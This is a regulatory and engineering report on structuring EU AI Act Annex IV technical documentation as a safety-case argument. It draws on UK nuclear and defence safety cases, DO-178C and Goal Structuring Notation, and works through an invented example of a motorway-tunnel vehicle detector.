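# Safety Cases and Goal Structuring Notation as a Model for EU AI Act Technical Documentation

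## The technical documentation the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale or into use, the company behind it must write technical documentation, and Annex IV of the Act lists what that documentation must contain. British nuclear and defence regulators use a different document called a safety case, which is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which shows the claims, the reasoning between them, the evidence, and the context and assumptions on which they rest. A safety case and an Annex IV file may contain exactly the same test reports, but only the safety case has to explain why those reports are enough.

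### Which systems, and who answers for them

The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, though many of its duties start later. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, from nine banned practices down to systems with minimal or no risk. Most of the documentation requirements apply to high-risk systems, the level just below the bans.

An AI system can be high-risk under either of two provisions. Article 6(1) covers a system that is a product, or a safety component of a product, regulated by one of the EU laws in Annex I (on medical devices or lifts, for example), if that product needs an assessment by an outside body. Article 6(2) covers a system whose purpose matches one of the uses in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list the eight areas these uses fall under: biometrics,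 critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Annex III's list of uses is exhaustive. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is still not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task.

Article 11 and Annex IV require the provider to draw up technical documentation, which this report calls the Annex IV file. The provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system in the course of their work.

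Conformity assessment establishes whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Sometimes the provider carries it out alone, and in other cases a notified body does, meaning an outside organisation designated by a national authority. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, only designated bodies may do this work, and only for the types of system their designation covers. Among Annex III systems, the designation scheme currently covers only biometrics.

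Following a harmonised standard makes it easier for a provider to show compliance. According to the European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission asks one or more of the three European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) for a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, anyone who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

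So far, providers have very few harmonised standards to follow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines of April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, on quality management, in July. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates the standard's citation in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026. EN 18286 covers how a provider runs its organisation. A provider who starts writing documentation today has no harmonised standard for accuracy or robustness and must show compliance another way.

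### A detector in a motorway tunnel

An invented system for detecting stopped vehicles in a motorway tunnel will serve as an example. Cameras film the lanes, and a neural network trained on labelled footage detects whether a vehicle has stopped. If one has, the system closes the lane by switching the signals above it to a red cross and alerting the control room. The network is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data and not from a written specification. A company sells the detector under its own name to the tunnel's operator, so the company is the provider and the operator is the deployer.

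If the detector misses a stopped vehicle, traffic keeps moving towards an obstacle in an enclosed space where a crash can start a fire. A false alarm closes a lane unnecessarily and forces drivers to merge suddenly. Making the detector more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms, so the provider has to choose a balance and take responsibility for it.

Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. Since the 2026 amendment, a safety component is one meant to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property, or one whose failure would endanger either. A device that closes a lane because a car has stopped in it clearly fits that definition.

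The European Commission reads the term more narrowly in its draft guidelines, which require a safety component in critical infrastructure to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly. One of the listed functions, though, is to trigger an action, such as a safe stop, when a dangerous condition occurs. The draft counts a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights as high-risk, but not a platform that only analyses traffic flow. On its help site for the Act, the Commission also excludes a tool that warns an electricity control room of coming outages as one precaution among several, because the tool does not act by itself. The automatic lane closure is therefore important to the detector's classification, and a version that only put a message on an operator's screen would be much harder to classify.

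ERTICO (2023), a European partnership for intelligent transport systems, argued that in road traffic the high-risk label should apply only to systems that support operational decisions or trigger automated ones, and only where a malfunction would pose a significant risk. Even under this industry reading, the lane-closing version would probably count as high-risk.

Applying the label here still requires two assumptions. Under the draft guidelines, it applies only if a Member State has identified the road operator as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on essential services, so we assume that the tunnel's operator has this status. The Commission also wants anyone classifying a system to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, so we assume that no other system would catch a vehicle that the cameras miss. The final guidelines could change either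 condition.

### The nine points of Annex IV

The Future of Life Institute's *Annex IV*, an annotated online copy of the legal text, shows how uneven the list is. Some points fill a page and others a single line. The file must contain "at least" this information, so far as it applies to the system:

1. A general description: the intended purpose, the provider's name, the version and its relation to earlier ones, the hardware and software around the system, the forms in which the provider supplies it, the user interface and the instructions for use. If the system is part of a product, the file needs photographs or illustrations of that product.
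2. The elements of the system and how the provider developed them. This is the longest point, with eight parts. They cover the development steps, including any pre-trained models from third parties; the design choices, with their "rationale and assumptions" and any trade-offs; the architecture and computing resources; the training data, where it came from and how people labelled and cleaned it; an assessment of the human oversight that the system needs; any changes planned in advance; the testing, with data, metrics, logs and signed and dated reports; and cybersecurity.
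3. Monitoring, functioning and control. Here the provider states what the system can and cannot do, how accurate it should be overall and for particular groups of people, which unintended outcomes and risks are foreseeable, what oversight is in place and what input data the system needs. For the tunnel detector, the effect of smoke or a dirty lens would belong here.
4. Why the performance metrics suit this system. The share of single images that the network labels correctly may be a poor metric for the detector, since what counts in a tunnel is whether it finds the stopped car within a few seconds.
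5. The risk management system that Article 9 requires.
6. Relevant changes that the provider makes to the system during its life.
7. The harmonised standards that the provider applied. Where there are none, the provider describes in detail the solutions it adopted to meet the Act's requirements and lists any other standards it used.
8. A copy of the EU declaration of conformity, the provider's formal statement that the system complies.
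9. The arrangements for checking performance after the system is on the market, including a monitoring plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for that plan by 2 September 2027.

### A duty to demonstrate, and a list

Article 11(1) governs Annex IV and requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation "in such a way as to demonstrate" that the system complies with the requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements, in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, concern risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The documentation must also give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess compliance, in clear and comprehensive form. The article then adds that the documentation must contain, "at a minimum", the elements in Annex IV. On the plain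 wording, the purpose of the documentation is to demonstrate compliance, and Annex IV sets only its minimum contents.

Most points in the Annex, by contrast, require a description, information, a list or a copy. A provider could file a document under every heading without connecting any test report to the requirement it is supposed to satisfy. Suppose the detector found 98 of 100 stopped vehicles in its test footage. The file has a place for that figure, the characteristics of the footage and the choice of metric, but no heading requires the provider to explain why 98 in 100 is good enough for this tunnel, or why footage from other tunnels is a fair guide to it. Point 5 comes close, because risk management includes judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it requires only a description of the risk management system.

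The Annex requires some reasoning as well as an inventory. Providers must explain their design choices, assess human oversight and justify their metrics. Point 7 goes furthest, since a provider without harmonised standards must describe how its own solutions meet the requirements. Providers will ordinarily have to do this while the standards are missing.

Article 11(1) prescribes no order or layout. A provider can write an inventory file, which lists the required documents and descriptions, or an argument-structured file, which organises the same material as claims of compliance, each linked to reasons and evidence. Either can contain everything in Annex IV.

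### What changed in 2026

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed them, citing late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including the tunnel detector, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of a product law listed in Annex I.

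The amendment also rewrote the part of Article 11(1) that contains the duty to demonstrate compliance, but it exempts no one from that duty. Small and medium-sized enterprises could already supply the Annex IV elements in a simplified manner. Now "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the official definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, can do the same. Firms that take this option must use a form that the Commission is to establish and that notified bodies must accept.

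The change is larger for machinery. Annex I has two sections, and the Act applies in full only to products under the laws in Section A. The European Union moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B, where Article 11 and most of the Act's other articles do not apply. The maker of an industrial press with an AI safety component therefore does not have to prepare an Annex IV file under the Act itself. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Civil aviation is also in Section B, and the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules. For products in Section A, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it may then limit some of the Act's requirements, including those on documentation.

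### The argument for an argument

A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false, such as "the detector finds stopped vehicles reliably enough for this tunnel". Evidence is material offered to support a claim, such as a test report. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, including its assumptions.

The case for an argument-structured file has four premises:

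1. The law requires a demonstration of compliance, and a collection of documents is not yet a demonstration.
2. Evidence about a learned component does not show compliance without stated reasons. A test result describes the detector's behaviour on the test footage, and somebody has to explain why it should hold for other traffic, other lighting and next year's vehicles.
3. A structured argument exposes missing reasons, because a claim with nothing underneath it is easy to see.
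4. Assessors can use such an argument to find the weak points of a file and judge it better than they otherwise would.

If all four premises hold, a provider should write its Annex IV file as an argument. The premises need different kinds of support because the first is a matter of legal interpretation, the second depends on how machine learning works, and the third and fourth are predictions about how people write and read documents. Those predictions could be false even if the first two premises are true.

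A respectable opposing view is that a fixed list works better. It costs less, since a company can file much of what its engineers have already produced and needs no specialist in writing arguments. It also makes files easier to compare, because an official with twenty of them finds the training data under the same heading in each and can easily see when a test report is missing. A list also makes weak evidence harder to disguise. A provider wants to conclude that its system complies, and fluent reasoning can make thin evidence look solid in a way that a bare table of results cannot.

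Someone who holds this view can also dispute the first premise, because the legislators could have required an argument but wrote a list instead. Perhaps "demonstrate" means only that the file must contain enough for a competent assessor to work out whether the system complies. The reference to necessary information in the same sentence gives that reading some support. But the list is a minimum, so a provider can keep every heading and add an argument. The disagreement is then mostly about whether the argument is worth adding.

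## Safety cases in nuclear, defence and aviation regulation

British regulators have long required safety arguments, first for nuclear sites and later for oil platforms and military equipment. Engineers usually quote the definition in Defence Standard 00-56, which the Ministry of Defence writes into its contracts. Issue 4, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for a system's safety in "a given application in a given environment". There are newer issues, but the ministry's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure for defence projects, still quotes this definition.

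### The definition, part by part

The standard explicitly requires the argument to show that the evidence is sufficient. It also calls for the argument to be in proportion to the risk, the complexity of the system and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances. A contractor fitting a well-known radio to a well-known truck can therefore give a much shorter argument than a company using a neural network to control motorway lanes.

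Evidence must be objective where possible, and diverse so that a mistake in one item does not invalidate the whole argument. For the tunnel detector, a provider might combine tests on recorded footage with trials in which staff park a car in the closed tunnel at night. Testing twice on the same footage would add little, because a labelling error would distort both results.

The safety argument covers only a given application in a given environment. The contractor must agree the system's boundaries and operating environment with the Duty Holder, the ministry official responsible for managing the system's safety. A system can include people and procedures as well as equipment, so the tunnel system would include the red-cross signals and the control-room staff. Its environment would include the lighting, the exhaust haze and the spray that lorries bring in on wet days. If the provider later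 sells the same detector for a tunnel with two-way traffic, the detector may be safe there, but the old safety case does not show this, so someone has to make a new argument.

The standard defines a system as safe when someone has demonstrated that its risk is as low as reasonably practicable and at least tolerable, and the system meets any applicable prescriptive safety requirements. A low-risk system does not meet this definition if nobody has demonstrated that its risk is low.

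The adjectives "compelling, comprehensible and valid" are the weakest part of the definition. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), object that these words make success a condition of being a safety case. A reviewer needs to be able to call a document a safety case and still reject it.

### Fires, inquiries and licences

In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale, on the Cumberland coast, caught fire and spread radioactive iodine over nearby farmland. Two years later Parliament required commercial operators to hold a licence for a nuclear site, but exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran Windscale. Operators now hold their licences under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965.

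Each licence carries standard conditions, and three of them matter most for safety cases. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains them in *Safety cases*, a guide it published for its inspectors in June 2026. Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Condition 14 requires the licensee to have arrangements for producing safety cases, and condition 15 requires arrangements for reviewing them periodically.

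According to ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* on condition 14, most licence conditions set goals and leave the specifics to the licensee. Condition 15, for example, does not fix how often a review must happen, but ONR expects one at least every ten years unless the licensee can justify a longer gap. The review compares the plant with current standards, checks that the safety case is still valid and looks ahead for at least another ten years. If the licensee cannot make an adequate case for that whole period, it needs one that holds for the time being and a strategy for getting safely to shutdown.

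The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after a worse accident, the explosions and fire that destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that the operator of every installation should submit a safety case to the regulator, and regulations in 1992 made this compulsory. Until then, inspectors had mostly checked platforms against detailed rules. ONR cites Cullen's view, from his later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, that the point of requiring safety cases is to get people to think hard about how to lower risks.

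Defence regulation also moved from prescribing methods to setting objectives. In the 1990s, 00-55, a companion standard to 00-56, prescribed methods for developing safety-critical software, including mathematical proof, and also required a software safety case. An interim issue of 00-56 in December 2004 replaced this with a more general approach, confirmed by Issue 4 in 2007, that required contractors to meet safety objectives by methods of their own choosing and justify the choice. Guidance on how to do so went into a separate, non-mandatory part.

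Prescriptive regulation specifies what a company must do, while goal-based regulation specifies the result and lets the company choose the means, which it must then justify. Goal-based rules cope better with new technology, but they require the reviewer to make a hard judgement about whether the company's evidence is sufficient, which prescriptive rules mostly avoid. *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4*, a conference paper named after the standard, describes the sufficiency of evidence as one of the subtlest questions in building a safety argument.

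### What a nuclear safety case contains

ONR's guide describes what a safety case typically includes, though it does not prescribe a table of contents. Some of the material, such as the company's policy, engineering standards and methods of analysis, defines safety for the site. The longest part demonstrates safety by describing the plant, setting out what could go wrong and the consequences, identifying the functions that keep people safe (cooling the fuel, for example) and showing that the equipment and staff can perform them. It must also cover radioactive waste and eventual decommissioning.

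The safety case has to specify what staff must do for its argument to hold. If the argument depends on a pump starting within a certain time, somebody has to test that pump, and the case should identify the test. Operating limits, maintenance schedules, training and emergency plans also follow from the argument. ONR treats a safety case as deficient if readers have to search the text for these requirements.

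ONR expects a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. One of its examples is the claim that nuclear fuel will keep its radioactive products sealed in during normal operation and foreseeable faults. Calculations, experiments and operating experience might support that claim, and the argument explains how. In its guide, ONR tells inspectors not to insist on any particular notation. Licensees can use diagrams or ordinary prose, provided they set out the logic.

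A safety case should also identify potential weaknesses in the design and in the case itself, and explain what has been done about them. ONR lists a "good news culture" among the symptoms of a poor safety case. Point 3 of Annex IV covers a system's limitations and foreseeable risks, but the annex has no heading for weaknesses in the provider's own reasoning.

The licensee must also own the safety case. Consultants may do much of the work, but the licensee remains legally responsible, must understand the case and its assumptions, and must have the technical ability to act on it. The people who operate and maintain the plant should help to prepare the case, because they know how the plant really runs.

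### As low as reasonably practicable

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires British employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", but not to remove every risk. Engineers usually call this reducing risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The courts settled the meaning of "reasonably practicable" in 1949, in a case about a miner's death. Under the defence standard's definition, a risk is ALARP once the company has demonstrated that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

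The word "grossly" tilts the comparison towards safety. Suppose adding heat sensors to the tunnel's cameras would cost €200,000 and prevent harm that the operator values at €150,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the sensors, but ALARP probably would not, because the cost is only a third higher than the benefit.

The defence standard combines this test with three bands of risk. Contractors can accept an unacceptable risk only in exceptional circumstances, and a tolerable one only once they have shown that it is ALARP. A broadly acceptable risk is low enough that they do not have to show this. To reduce a risk, contractors should first try to eliminate the hazard, then add engineered protection, and only then rely on people to act correctly.

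The AI Act uses a different test from ALARP. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and it does not mention cost. A provider that copied an ALARP argument into an Annex IV file would still have to show that it met the Act's standard.

### Risk assessments, checklists and certificates

A risk assessment estimates how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Contractors under 00-56 must produce one, but their safety case must also show that the search for hazards was adequate and that the techniques suited the job. ONR usually accepts a risk assessment as the safety case when work on a nuclear site has little effect on nuclear safety and is similar to work in hospitals and factories, which manage radiation mainly through risk assessments.

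A compliance checklist records which requirements a company has met. Alongside the safety case, the defence standard requires a checklist in the form of a matrix, showing which clauses the contractor has complied with and why it has not complied with the rest. A full matrix shows that the contractor followed the standard, but the contractor still has to show in the safety case that the vehicle or missile is safe.

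Under 00-56, the contractor and the Duty Holder accept a system's risks when they agree that the evidence is sufficient, and the safety case gives them the grounds for agreeing. The AI Act's declaration of conformity, like a certificate, records a decision, but a reader could not reconstruct the reasons from it.

The safety case report summarises the safety case on a given date, while the case itself is supposed to keep changing as the system does.

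### Civil aircraft software works differently

Developers of software for civil aircraft mostly work to DO-178C rather than writing safety cases. The American standards body RTCA published DO-178C in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published a document with the same content. Holloway (2015), in an earlier *Explicate ’78* paper, describes compliance with the previous edition as the main route to approval for about two decades.

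DO-178C sorts software into five levels according to the worst effect that a failure could have on the aircraft, and each level comes with a fixed set of objectives. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, from a company that sells software testing tools, gives the numbers:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
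| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None on safety | 0 | 0 |

From Level C upwards, the objectives also cover the detailed design and the source code, which helps to explain why their number rises from 26 at Level D to 62 at Level C.

Under *AMC 20-115D* (2017), airborne software guidance from the EU aviation regulator EASA, a developer that uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for its software's level. EASA will also accept another method if the developer shows that it gives an equivalent level of safety. DO-178C suggests activities for meeting each objective, but developers can propose others.

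Safety cases are common elsewhere in aviation. Regulation (EU) 2017/373 requires providers of air traffic services to support changes to their systems with a documented argument that safety criteria will be met and stay met. EU law already contains an express duty to argue, then, though whether Article 11 of the AI Act imposes one is open to dispute. British military aircraft also need safety cases. *MASSC Issue 3*, the UK government's manual on these cases, stresses the primacy of the argument. This emphasis follows an inquiry that condemned the safety case for a Nimrod aircraft that exploded in 2006.

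### The argument that DO-178C leaves out

Every objective in DO-178C is there because somebody thought it would make software safer. Holloway and Graydon tried to recover that reasoning and write it down as an explicit argument. They kept to the wording of the standard, guessed as little as possible and put off judging the argument until they had finished it.

At Level D, the top claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. This claim is supported by two others, that the software's high-level requirements properly reflect the requirements the aircraft's designers gave to the software, and that the finished code satisfies those high-level requirements. A second argument, about planning, configuration management and quality assurance, gives grounds for trusting the evidence.

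The claim is about safety, but both supporting statements are about correctness. They support the claim only because a separate safety process, outside DO-178C, has already put everything that safety needs into the requirements. If that process fails, a developer can follow the standard perfectly and still faithfully implement dangerous requirements. This dependence is not easy to see in the printed list, and Holloway and Graydon think some critics have missed it.

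They also found that many of the reasons were missing. At Level D, the high-level requirements must comply with the system requirements, be accurate and consistent, and be traceable to their source. Neither the standard nor its supporting documents explain why these checks are enough, so the researchers could write only that satisfying them is sufficient. Level C adds further checks, also without explanation. The committee that wrote DO-178C could not easily have filled these gaps, because its members broadly agreed on the objectives but agreed little on the reasons for them, and even less on why an objective belonged at one level and not another.

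Both sides of the debate over Annex IV can use this finding. An unexplained list is hard to adapt when the technology changes, because nobody can tell which items still serve their purpose. But experts agreed on the list even though they could not agree on the reasons for it, and the software built with it has a good safety record. It is uncertain how much the list contributed to that record. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, point out that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even about what "work" would mean.

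### Overarching Properties

The NASA study suggested that regulators could base approval on an argument instead. By then the FAA had already begun to explore the idea, at a workshop in December 2015. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, describes the result, three properties that together are meant to justify approving a product for use on an aircraft:

- Intent: the written description of the product's behaviour correctly and completely captures what the people concerned need, including what safety and the law require.
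- Correctness: the product does what the description requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

A regulator could confidently approve a product if they knew that these properties were sufficient and that the product had all of them. Holloway acknowledges that people assume the properties are sufficient but nobody has conclusively demonstrated it, and that for almost any real product, nobody can be certain that it has them all.

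During 2017 and 2018 the working group behind the properties tried to write criteria for judging whether a product had them. Case studies by a European research project exposed deficiencies in the criteria, and the group turned to requiring an explicit argument from the applicant. This is probably the most useful episode for anyone designing an Annex IV file, because the group came from the field that produced DO-178C and had every reason to want criteria, but could not write workable ones for properties this general.

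Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, explain when each approach fits. Checklists are efficient where industry and regulators agree on both the objectives and the ways to meet them, as they usually do for mature technology. Where they don't agree, the applicant has to propose and justify the objectives too. One of their examples is a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. Its developers could establish Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because their data did not fully represent real use. Daw and Holloway count this as a success for the method because it exposed the gap. However, they are advocates of the method, and a checklist item on representative data might have exposed the gap too.

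### Two models for an Annex IV file

Under the nuclear model, a licensee must explain to ONR why its plant is safe, and ONR expects the licensee's own staff to understand the explanation. Filling in every section of a document is not enough to defend a design. This approach suits unusual systems, but it is expensive and depends on a regulator with enough expertise to tell a sound explanation from one that is only well written.

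DO-178C sets fixed objectives that anyone can use to compare products. An assessor who has seen ten Level C projects knows what to look for in the eleventh. The committee that wrote the standard worked for more than six years, so its objectives have had far more scrutiny than any single company's argument is likely to get.

Annex IV offers less than either. An objective in DO-178C is a statement that could be false, such as "the high-level requirements are accurate and consistent", and the developer must produce evidence for it. Most headings in Annex IV require only a description, so an inventory file is weaker than the aviation checklist it resembles. Harmonised standards could eventually supply the missing objectives. Until they do, the maker of the tunnel detector is in the position Daw and Holloway describe, with no agreed objectives to meet, and must justify its own.

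The nuclear model does not fit the AI Act well either. A nuclear licensee writes the safety case, runs the plant and is responsible for both, whereas the AI Act makes the provider responsible for the technical documentation and the deployer responsible for the daily operation of the system. Defence is a closer match, because the contractor produces the safety case on behalf of the Duty Holder and has to pass on whatever safety information others need. Under the AI Act, the tunnel's operator will receive instructions for use, but Article 11 gives it no right to see the Annex IV file, so the staff monitoring the tunnel may never read the provider's safety argument, even if it is excellent.

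## Goal Structuring Notation: elements, rules and a worked diagram

Goal Structuring Notation is the most widely used graphical notation for assurance cases, according to *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on building them. An assurance case has the same form as a safety case but can be about any property, such as security or fairness.

Researchers at the University of York created GSN in the early 1990s, and Tim Kelly developed it further in his 1998 doctoral thesis there. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes the practical problem GSN addressed. In the safety cases Kelly reviewed, companies often supplied hundreds of pages of analysis but hardly explained what it showed. When they did write out an argument, the prose could be ambiguous and full of cross-references, so engineers and regulators understood the company's claims differently. Early users of GSN included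 the teams working on the Eurofighter's avionics and the extension of London's Jubilee line.

The current rules are in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British organisation for engineers in this field.

### Elements and links

GSN has six core elements and a marker for unfinished work. The examples here are for the tunnel detector.

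| Element | Shape | What the author writes in it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | One claim, as a sentence that is true or false | The detector finds stopped vehicles at night |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A short description of how the goals below support the goal above | Argument over each lighting condition |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Night trial report, section 4 |
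| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | A definition, or a reference to a document, that fixes what a goal or strategy means | Tunnel operating conditions, issue 2 |
| Assumption | Oval with an A | A sentence that the author takes as true without support | Tunnel staff clean the lenses every month |
| Justification | Oval with a J | A reason for choosing or wording a goal or strategy | Lighting affects the cameras more than traffic does |
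| Undeveloped marker | Hollow diamond under a goal or strategy | Nothing: it shows that the author has not developed the argument further | Under "The detector finds stopped vehicles in smoke" |

An arrow with a solid head means "supported by" and runs down from a goal to the subgoal, strategy or solution that supports it. A strategy can lead only to goals, so an author cannot attach a test report directly to a strategy. An arrow with a hollow head means "in context of" and connects a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification beside it. The arrows must never form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

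Context and assumptions apply to everything below the point where the author attaches them. If the assumption of clean lenses is attached to the top goal of the tunnel argument, it also applies to every goal underneath, and the author does not need to repeat it. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

A solution is only a reference and makes no claim. The sentence "the detector passed its night trial" must therefore go in a goal, where a reader can dispute it, and the circle below it contains only the name of the report. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) follows the same rule in its GSN argument for a highly capable AI model.

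Strategies make no claims either. Under SCSC's test, an author should be able to delete every strategy from the diagram without changing the logic. If two strategies lead down from one goal, the goal needs both lines of argument.

### The control-system example

Origin Consulting (York)'s *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011) introduced the notation with a diagram about an unnamed control system, and SCSC still discusses this example in version 3. The top goal, G1, is that the control system is acceptably safe to operate. Context boxes refer to the system's definition and its operating role, so readers can find out which system and use the claim covers. Two goals support G1, one about hazards and one about software.

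The hazard goal, G2, is that all identified hazards "have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated". The strategy is to argue over each identified hazard, and a context box refers to the analysis that found them. There are three hazards, so there are three goals:

- Hazard H1 has been eliminated. The evidence is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification.
- The probability of hazard H2 is below one in a million per year.
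- The probability of hazard H3 is below one in a thousand per year.

A fault tree analysis, which shows how component failures could combine to cause a hazard, supports both probabilities. The diagram also refers to a document of tolerability targets, where a reader would look for why H3 is allowed to be a thousand times more likely than H2.

The software goal, G3, is that the developers built the software to a safety integrity level (SIL) that suits the hazards. SILs run from 1 to 4, with 4 the most rigorous. The strategy divides the software between a primary protection system, developed to SIL 4, and a secondary one, developed to SIL 2. Records of the development process support each claim.

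The hazard branch depends on the assumption that all hazards have been identified. If the analysts missed a fourth hazard, all three hazard goals could be true and the system could still be dangerous. The software branch has a similar weakness. Its justification is that the allocation of SILs is "correct and complete". A justification should explain a choice, but this one is a claim that could be false, and the diagram includes no evidence for it. SCSC points out that a reader could reasonably ask whether anyone has shown that SIL 4 and SIL 2 suit these hazards. The author could answer by turning the justification into a goal and supporting it.

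The same reasoning can also be written as prose. *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023) presents a close variant, about a map system, both as a GSN diagram and as structured prose. A provider could therefore include such an argument in an Annex IV file without a diagram.

### Kelly's six steps

In his thesis Kelly set out a method for building a goal structure from the top down. SCSC illustrates it with an industrial press in a fictional factory, the CCC Whatford Plant:

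1. Identify the goal. The press is acceptably safe to operate within the plant.
2. Define the basis of the goal. Context boxes refer to the design of the press, its operation and the plant. "Acceptably safe" has no definition at this stage, because the argument underneath will show what it means for this press.
3. Identify the strategy. The author chooses two, one addressing every identified operating hazard and another showing compliance with every applicable safety standard and regulation.
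4. Define the basis of the strategy. The author adds references to the list of hazards and the list of standards, along with any assumptions or justifications.
5. Elaborate the strategy. Each hazard gets a goal, such as that the risk of the plunger trapping an operator's hands is sufficiently mitigated. Each standard gets a goal too. The author then goes back to step 1 for every new goal.
6. Identify the solution. Once a goal is simple enough for evidence to support it directly, the author cites the evidence. An inspection report, for instance, supports the claim that the press has adequate protective features.

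At step 6, authors often find that the evidence is missing or does not quite cover the goal. If they can't get more evidence, SCSC tells them to weaken the goal until the evidence supports it, and then to check every goal above it. Suppose the detector's night trials included cars and lorries but no motorcycles. The goal about night-time detection must then exclude motorcycles, and so must the goals above it, unless the provider finds another way to protect a rider who has stopped in the dark.

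An author can also start from the evidence, which will appeal to a provider who already has test reports. For each report, the author writes a goal stating what it shows, then combines these goals into broader ones until they reach a top goal. SCSC recommends this only for people experienced in GSN, because it takes skill to see which combinations will be useful. It also warns authors not to manipulate evidence to support goals that the evidence does not directly address.

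### A badly formed goal and its repair

Suppose that the provider of the tunnel detector writes this goal:

> Testing shows that the detector is accurate and closes the lane in a timely manner under normal conditions.

A goal should contain one claim, and this one contains two, about finding vehicles and about closing the lane. A reader who accepts the first and doubts the second has no way to show it on the diagram. "Timely" and "normal" are both on SCSC's list of words that mean almost nothing without a definition, and "accurate" is no better here. The mention of testing belongs in a solution. A repaired version might look like this:

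- Goal: The detector finds at least 98% of vehicles that stop in the tunnel.
- Goal: The system closes the lane within five seconds of finding a stopped vehicle.
- Context for both goals: Tunnel operating conditions, issue 2.
- Solution for the first goal: Detection test report, section 4.
- Solution for the second goal: Lane-closure timing report, section 2.

The repair makes it possible to see a problem that was hidden in the original sentence. If the detection report covers only recorded footage, the provider needs at least one more goal to link the footage to the tunnel. SCSC calls a gap like this a leap of faith. Its example goes straight from the claim that a press is safe to the claim that a safety cage surrounds the drive belts. SCSC fills the gap by adding a goal about the hazard the cage controls, which is an operator's hands getting caught in the machinery.

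Top goals are often too broad. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* recommends "acceptably safe to operate within Operating Concept Y" over "acceptably safe", for the same reason that Defence Standard 00-56 ties a safety case to a given application and environment.

### Patterns, modules and contracts

The diagram for a real system can run to many pages, and much of it may repeat. Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Patterns*, observed that engineers were already informally reusing arguments that had worked before. A GSN pattern is an argument with blanks in it, such as "{System X} is acceptably safe". Extra symbols on the links show which parts the author may repeat or leave out, and where to choose between alternatives. The author then fills in the blanks and makes these choices for a particular system.

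A highly repetitive argument can stay as a single template with a table of details. SCSC gives an aircraft example in which one template covers both the brake software, with three hazards, and the fuel software, with two. A company selling its detector to twenty tunnels could do the same, with a row for each tunnel. But someone could add a row for another tunnel without noticing that it breaks one of the template's assumptions. SCSC therefore wants every pattern to come with a description of when it applies and what work remains after it is used.

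Modules divide a large argument into parts that different people can write. Each module has an interface, which lists the goals that other modules can cite, the goals that must be supported elsewhere, and the context that applies to them. A supplier can publish the interface and keep the rest of its argument private. For the tunnel, the camera manufacturer might publish a goal about image quality in low light, which the detector's provider could cite without seeing the manufacturer's design.

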